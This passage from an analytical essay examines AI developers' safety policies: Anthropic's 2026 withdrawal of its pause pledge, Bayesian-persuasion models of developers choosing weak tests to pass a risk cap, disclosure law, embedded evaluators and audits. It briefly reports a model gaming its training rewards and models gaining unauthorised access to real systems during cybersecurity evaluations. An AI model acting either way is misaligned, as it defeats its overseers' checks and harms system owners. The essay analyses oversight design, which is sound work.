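Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a clearer case of a planner abandoning its own plan. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the old policy matched each level of capability with safety and security measures to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not meet them. Version 3.0 removed that general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals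 do not.

Anthropic gives three reasons. The evidence about whether a model has passed a threshold is often too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Governments have become less interested in regulating AI safety. And one company may be unable to implement some of the measures that more capable models would need. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that pledged to pause until such security exists could be pausing indefinitely.

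The current policy also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. A rule that limits the risk from one company could therefore increase the overall risk.

This argument depends on how much a pause would raise the risk from other developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk from all developers is 3%, of which the careful one contributes 0.5 percentage points. Pausing removes that contribution, but the world still becomes more dangerous if the risk from the other developers rises by more than 0.5 points as a result. Anthropic describes this rise but gives no figure for it, and people who disagree about its size will disagree about the pledge. Any other developer could make the same argument, and no developer would pause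 if they all did.

In Strotz's terms, the old pledge was an attempt at precommitment. Anthropic expected to be tempted later to release a model that it would earlier have judged too dangerous, and it made the pledge to stop itself from doing so. The pledge lasted while it was affordable, and it did some good in that time. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to develop better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and that it put this level of protection into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

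By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". A myopic company would have kept the pledge until it had to pause and then broken it. Anthropic looked ahead, concluded that it should not carry out the pledge, and withdrew it early. This makes it more like the sophisticated traveller, who rejects a route because they foresee that they would not follow it to the end.

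The sophisticated traveller works this out before leaving, whereas Anthropic had already made its promise. The promise was valuable partly because of its effect on others. Anthropic had hoped it would encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, and some did. When a company withdraws a commitment because keeping it would probably be burdensome, rivals and governments have less reason to trust its next one. Withdrawing early is more honest than breaking the commitment at the last moment, but it still reduces trust somewhat.

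Unforeseen circumstances can be a good reason to revise a plan, and Anthropic says it learned unexpected things about the ambiguity of its thresholds and about government. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and earlier versions of the policy had allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic made the general change before any rival had done this. The change is therefore partly a response to new information and partly a reversal on a point the plan had already covered.

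That summer, within six months of Anthropic's change, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and its largest run for longer, without waiting for its rivals. It said the cost and the delay to its research were great. So a developer can pause alone for a few weeks to fix a problem it knows how to fix. We can infer little from this about the case that worried Anthropic, in which no developer knows how to meet the standard and the pause has no obvious end.

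Anthropic has retained some narrower promises to delay, which apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other case.

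These promises are easier to keep than the old one because they apply when a company loses less by delaying. A company with a long lead can wait without letting a careless competitor take the market, and a company whose competitors are all careful gives up little by matching them. But neither promise applies to a close race in which some competitors are careless, where the total risk may be highest.

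Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. It admits that it will often lack the information to be sure, and the first promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and one gave the Trust more power. Still, Anthropic can amend its own rules with its board's consent, so it is bound less tightly than Odysseus, whose crew had orders not to untie him however much he asked.

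## Incentives to evaluate less, and rules against them

A company that can amend its own rules can usually also choose its own tests. So far, the developer in the release example has only accepted or refused tests that someone else designed. Under a re-applied cap, a developer who designs the test can do better by making it just accurate enough to permit release.

### The most profitable test

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being faulty, the re-applied cap is 5% and a release is worth 100. Without a test, the developer has to withhold the system and gets 0. With a perfect test, the developer has a 90% chance of finding the system sound and releasing it, for an expected value of 90.

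Now suppose the developer builds a test that passes every sound system and also passes a share m of the faulty ones. The chance that a passing system is faulty is

0.1m / (0.9 + 0.1m).

The cap permits release if this risk is no more than 5%, so m can be as high as 9/19, or about 47%. At that maximum, the test passes 94.7% of systems, each with a risk of exactly 5%.

| Test | Expected benefit | Probability of harm |
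|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Perfect | 90 | 0% |
| Misses 47% of faults | 94.7 | 4.7% |

The developer earns 4.7 more with the coarse test than with the perfect one because it can release some faulty systems without knowing which they are. The coarse test is also the only option in the table that leads to any harm.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) solved the general problem behind this example. They imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result honestly. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven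 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

In the release example, the developer corresponds to the prosecutor and the cap to the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under the prosecutor's best design, the judge acquits only when certain of innocence and convicts only when the evidence barely supports it. Likewise, every system the developer withholds is certainly faulty, and every system it releases has a probability of being faulty exactly at the cap.

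The best possible score has a simple geometric form. Take the earlier graph of v(p), which drops from 100 to 0 at the cap, and stretch a string tightly over the top of it. The string's height at each p is the most that any test can achieve:

V(p) = 100 if p ≤ α,

V(p) = 100(1 − p)/(1 − α) if p > α.

Below the cap α, no test has positive value, so the string lies on the graph. Above it, the best coarse test is worth 1/(1 − α) times as much as a perfect one. The advantage is about 5% when the cap is 5% and about 1% when the cap is 1%, so a strict cap leaves little to gain from choosing a coarse test.

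### Which assumptions matter

In practice, a developer can't tune a test to miss exactly 47% of faults, but it can choose a shorter test or less skilled testers. It can gain at most 94.7 by doing so.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same whether the prosecutor must report honestly or may withhold evidence, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor presents. The result does not cover tests that only the prosecutor knows about.

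The model also assumes that both sides start with the same estimate of risk. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* drops this assumption. In the release example, disagreement would not change the developer's choice. If the developer puts the chance of a fault at 2% and a regulator who applies the cap puts it at 10%, the most profitable test still misses 47% of faults, because the regulator's estimate decides what the developer may release.

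The most important assumption is that the developer gives no weight to harm below the cap. Harm can cost a developer money through lawsuits and lost customers, and its staff may care about the victims. Let λ be the developer's loss from one harm. Each faulty system that the coarse test misses brings in 100 and causes a loss of λ, so the developer does better with the coarse test than the perfect one only if λ is less than 100, the revenue from one release. The same condition applies to skipping a perfect test below the cap.

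That will often be false for a catastrophe. A company that could not pay for all the damage might still lose everything it owns, which is usually more than the profit from one model. It is more likely to be true for harm that nobody can trace to the developer.

Concern about harm gives developers less reason to run weak tests than conclusive ones. As shown earlier, a developer who counts each harm as a loss of 1,000 and faces a 5% cap loses 49 by running the test that certifies one system in a hundred. Real developers thus have more reason to avoid tests that may be inconclusive than conclusive ones. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its biology tests suggests that inconclusive results are common.

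Developers also test to find faults they can repair. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being faulty, and repairing it reduces its net benefit from 100 to 80. With a perfect test, a developer who counts only the benefit expects 95 from sound systems and 0.05 × 80 = 4 from repaired ones. The total of 99 is below the 100 from releasing untested, so repair reduces the loss from testing but doesn't eliminate it. However, many faults also make a product less useful. If an unrepaired faulty system were worth only 50, releasing untested would yield 97.5 on average, and the test would be worth +1.5.

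Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes costly searches of this kind. In February, the company discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was finding ways to earn its training rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to overhaul the system behind them. It found problems in over 10% of the tasks and fixed those tasks before using them again. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns training, when a developer has more time to fix problems than it would after a test just before release.

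### What disclosure rules do to testing

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which a company must tell customers about the dangers it discovers but may still sell the product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so testing is worth less to the company and fewer companies test.

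In a numerical example of the model, customers value a product at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common, and the product costs nothing to make. The expected harm to a buyer is either $0 or $40, with equal probability, and buyers bear it themselves. If everyone knows that the product is harmless, the company's best price is $50, which earns it $25 per potential customer. If everyone knows that the harm is $40, it charges $30 and earns $9. If nobody knows, buyers assume a harm of $20, and the company charges $40 and earns $16.

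Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests expects (25 + 9)/2 = $17, so the test is worth $1. Under voluntary disclosure, the company can hide a bad result. If so few companies test that buyers still take silence to mean a harm of about $20, the company expects (25 + 16)/2 = $20.50, and the test is worth $4.50.

Compulsory disclosure lowers the test's value in this example but leaves it positive. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the value stays positive throughout their model. A company that learns bad news can lower its price and keep some of its customers. A cap takes away that option. Suppose the law also bans any product with an expected harm above $30. An untested product is legal and still earns $16. After a test, the company earns $25 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $12.50, so the test is worth −$3.50.

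Strict liability requires a company to pay for all the harm its products cause, however careful it was. Buyers then have no reason to care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that making disclosure compulsory has no effect. The company takes the risk into account because it pays for the harm. This works only if the company can pay, which is doubtful for the kind of harm OpenAI classes as severe. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, the results are essentially the same as without liability.

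Economists disagree about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose what they find. In the 2010 model, voluntary disclosure can be better for society because the extra testing gives customers more good news, which may outweigh the silence about bad news. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers usually know more than their customers, which weakens the case for relying on disclosure alone.

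### Evidence from AI developers

A missing or narrow test does not by itself show that a developer was avoiding bad news, because time pressure and cost can also lead developers to cut tests. But those pressures should reduce testing at every level of risk. A developer trying to stay within a re-applied cap would avoid tests mainly when it thought its model was just below the limit, and would seek them out when it thought the model was above it. Outsiders can rarely check for this pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither a numerical cap nor an estimate of each model's risk before testing.

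Anthropic admits that its work on monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Its staff also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. Anthropic attributes the trouble with training tasks to producing them faster than it could check them. That explanation is plausible and unrelated to any cap, although reviewers under pressure to keep training going also have a reason to doubt a warning.

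Anthropic, however, later reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of how badly its models could behave in cybersecurity tests, and that it had since added evaluations for that behaviour. A developer who wanted to know less would probably not have done so voluntarily, though public incidents had already made ignorance harder to defend.

According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they are right, OpenAI punished people for sharing information about safety, but that would not show that it had skipped a test to stay under a risk threshold.

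### When the test itself is dangerous

Another reason to stop testing is that a test can cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Such evaluations often run models without their usual safeguards to measure everything they can do. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed both after improving isolation and monitoring.

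This danger comes from running the test and does not affect the value of the result. In the release example, a perfect test is worth 45 to the developer who has no cap and counts each harm as a loss of 1,000. If running the test carried a 1% chance of causing a similar harm, the expected loss would be 10 and the test would still be worth 35. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 4.5%.

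A capped developer who counts only the benefit would refuse the same test even if it were perfectly safe. So one way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether the developer resumes testing once someone makes it safer. A developer worried about the danger should resume, as Anthropic did, while one avoiding the result would look for another reason to wait.

### Who chooses the test

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor still gains. Publishing test methods is therefore not enough to remove a developer's advantage. But if a regulator ran a perfect test on every system that passed the developer's own, the developer would gain nothing from using a coarse test, and its expected benefit would fall from 94.7 to 90.

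Even an imperfect mandatory test can prevent much of the harm. Suppose the law requires a test that catches 80% of faulty systems and never flags a sound one. A developer whose system has a 10% chance of being faulty gets 92, and the probability of harm is 2% instead of 4.7%. If the chance is 5%, the developer would otherwise have released the system untested. With the test, the developer gets 96, and the probability of harm falls from 5% to 1%.

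In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. Of the remedies discussed here, this one would leave the developer with the least control over the decision.

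However, a required test covers only the dangers the regulator thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. AI developers keep discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and an agency would need the power to add to it.

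Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit them to check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff will take part, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it may require redactions in categories agreed in advance.

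Evaluators with this access could notice that a company had cancelled or weakened a test and could tell the public, which makes deliberate ignorance more embarrassing. But the pledge does not let them order a test or stop a release. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The lack of authority is the strongest objection, because better staffing or stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not fix it.

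Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess raise a similar difficulty. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, will pay for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. The joint group appears to break the letter's condition on other business.

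OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. These arrangements are voluntary, so each company can decide how much of its promise to keep.

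Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but do not require independent audits.

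The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer describes in that framework how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An audit can therefore expose a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but a developer may pass if it never promised the test. This could encourage companies to promise less. The bill makes it harder to drop promises quietly by requiring a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

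### Presuming that an untested system is dangerous

A regulator can also leave the choice of test to the developer but make ignorance unprofitable. Suppose the regulator presumes that every untested system has a chance P of being faulty, with P above the cap, and accepts a lower figure only on the strength of a test. If the test never flags a sound system, the largest share of faults it may miss is

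m = α(1 − P) / ((1 − α)P).

The table applies this to a system whose true chance of being faulty is 5%, under a 5% cap. The developer always chooses the least accurate test that permits release.

| Presumed chance of a fault | Share of faults the test may miss | Actual probability of harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 100 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 97.4 |
| 20% | 21% | 1.1% | 96.1 |
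| 50% | 5% | 0.3% | 95.3 |

In the first row, a test that misses every fault is enough, so the developer might as well not test. As the presumption rises, the developer needs a more accurate test. Releasing untested now earns nothing, so a perfect test is worth +95 to this developer instead of −5. Customers may make a similar presumption even if no law requires it. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if companies have some idea of their own products' risks, buyers will treat a decision not to test as a sign that a product is more dangerous than average.

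A high presumption makes developers withhold sound systems when good tests do not exist. The imperfect test described at the beginning catches 80% of faulty systems and flags 10% of sound ones. If the regulator presumes a 20% chance of a fault, a pass lowers it only to about 5.3%, still over the cap. The developer then has to withhold every system, although a system that passes really has only about a 1% chance of being faulty. The regulator also needs an independent estimate of how many faults each test misses, because a developer who can exaggerate a test's accuracy has no need to improve it.
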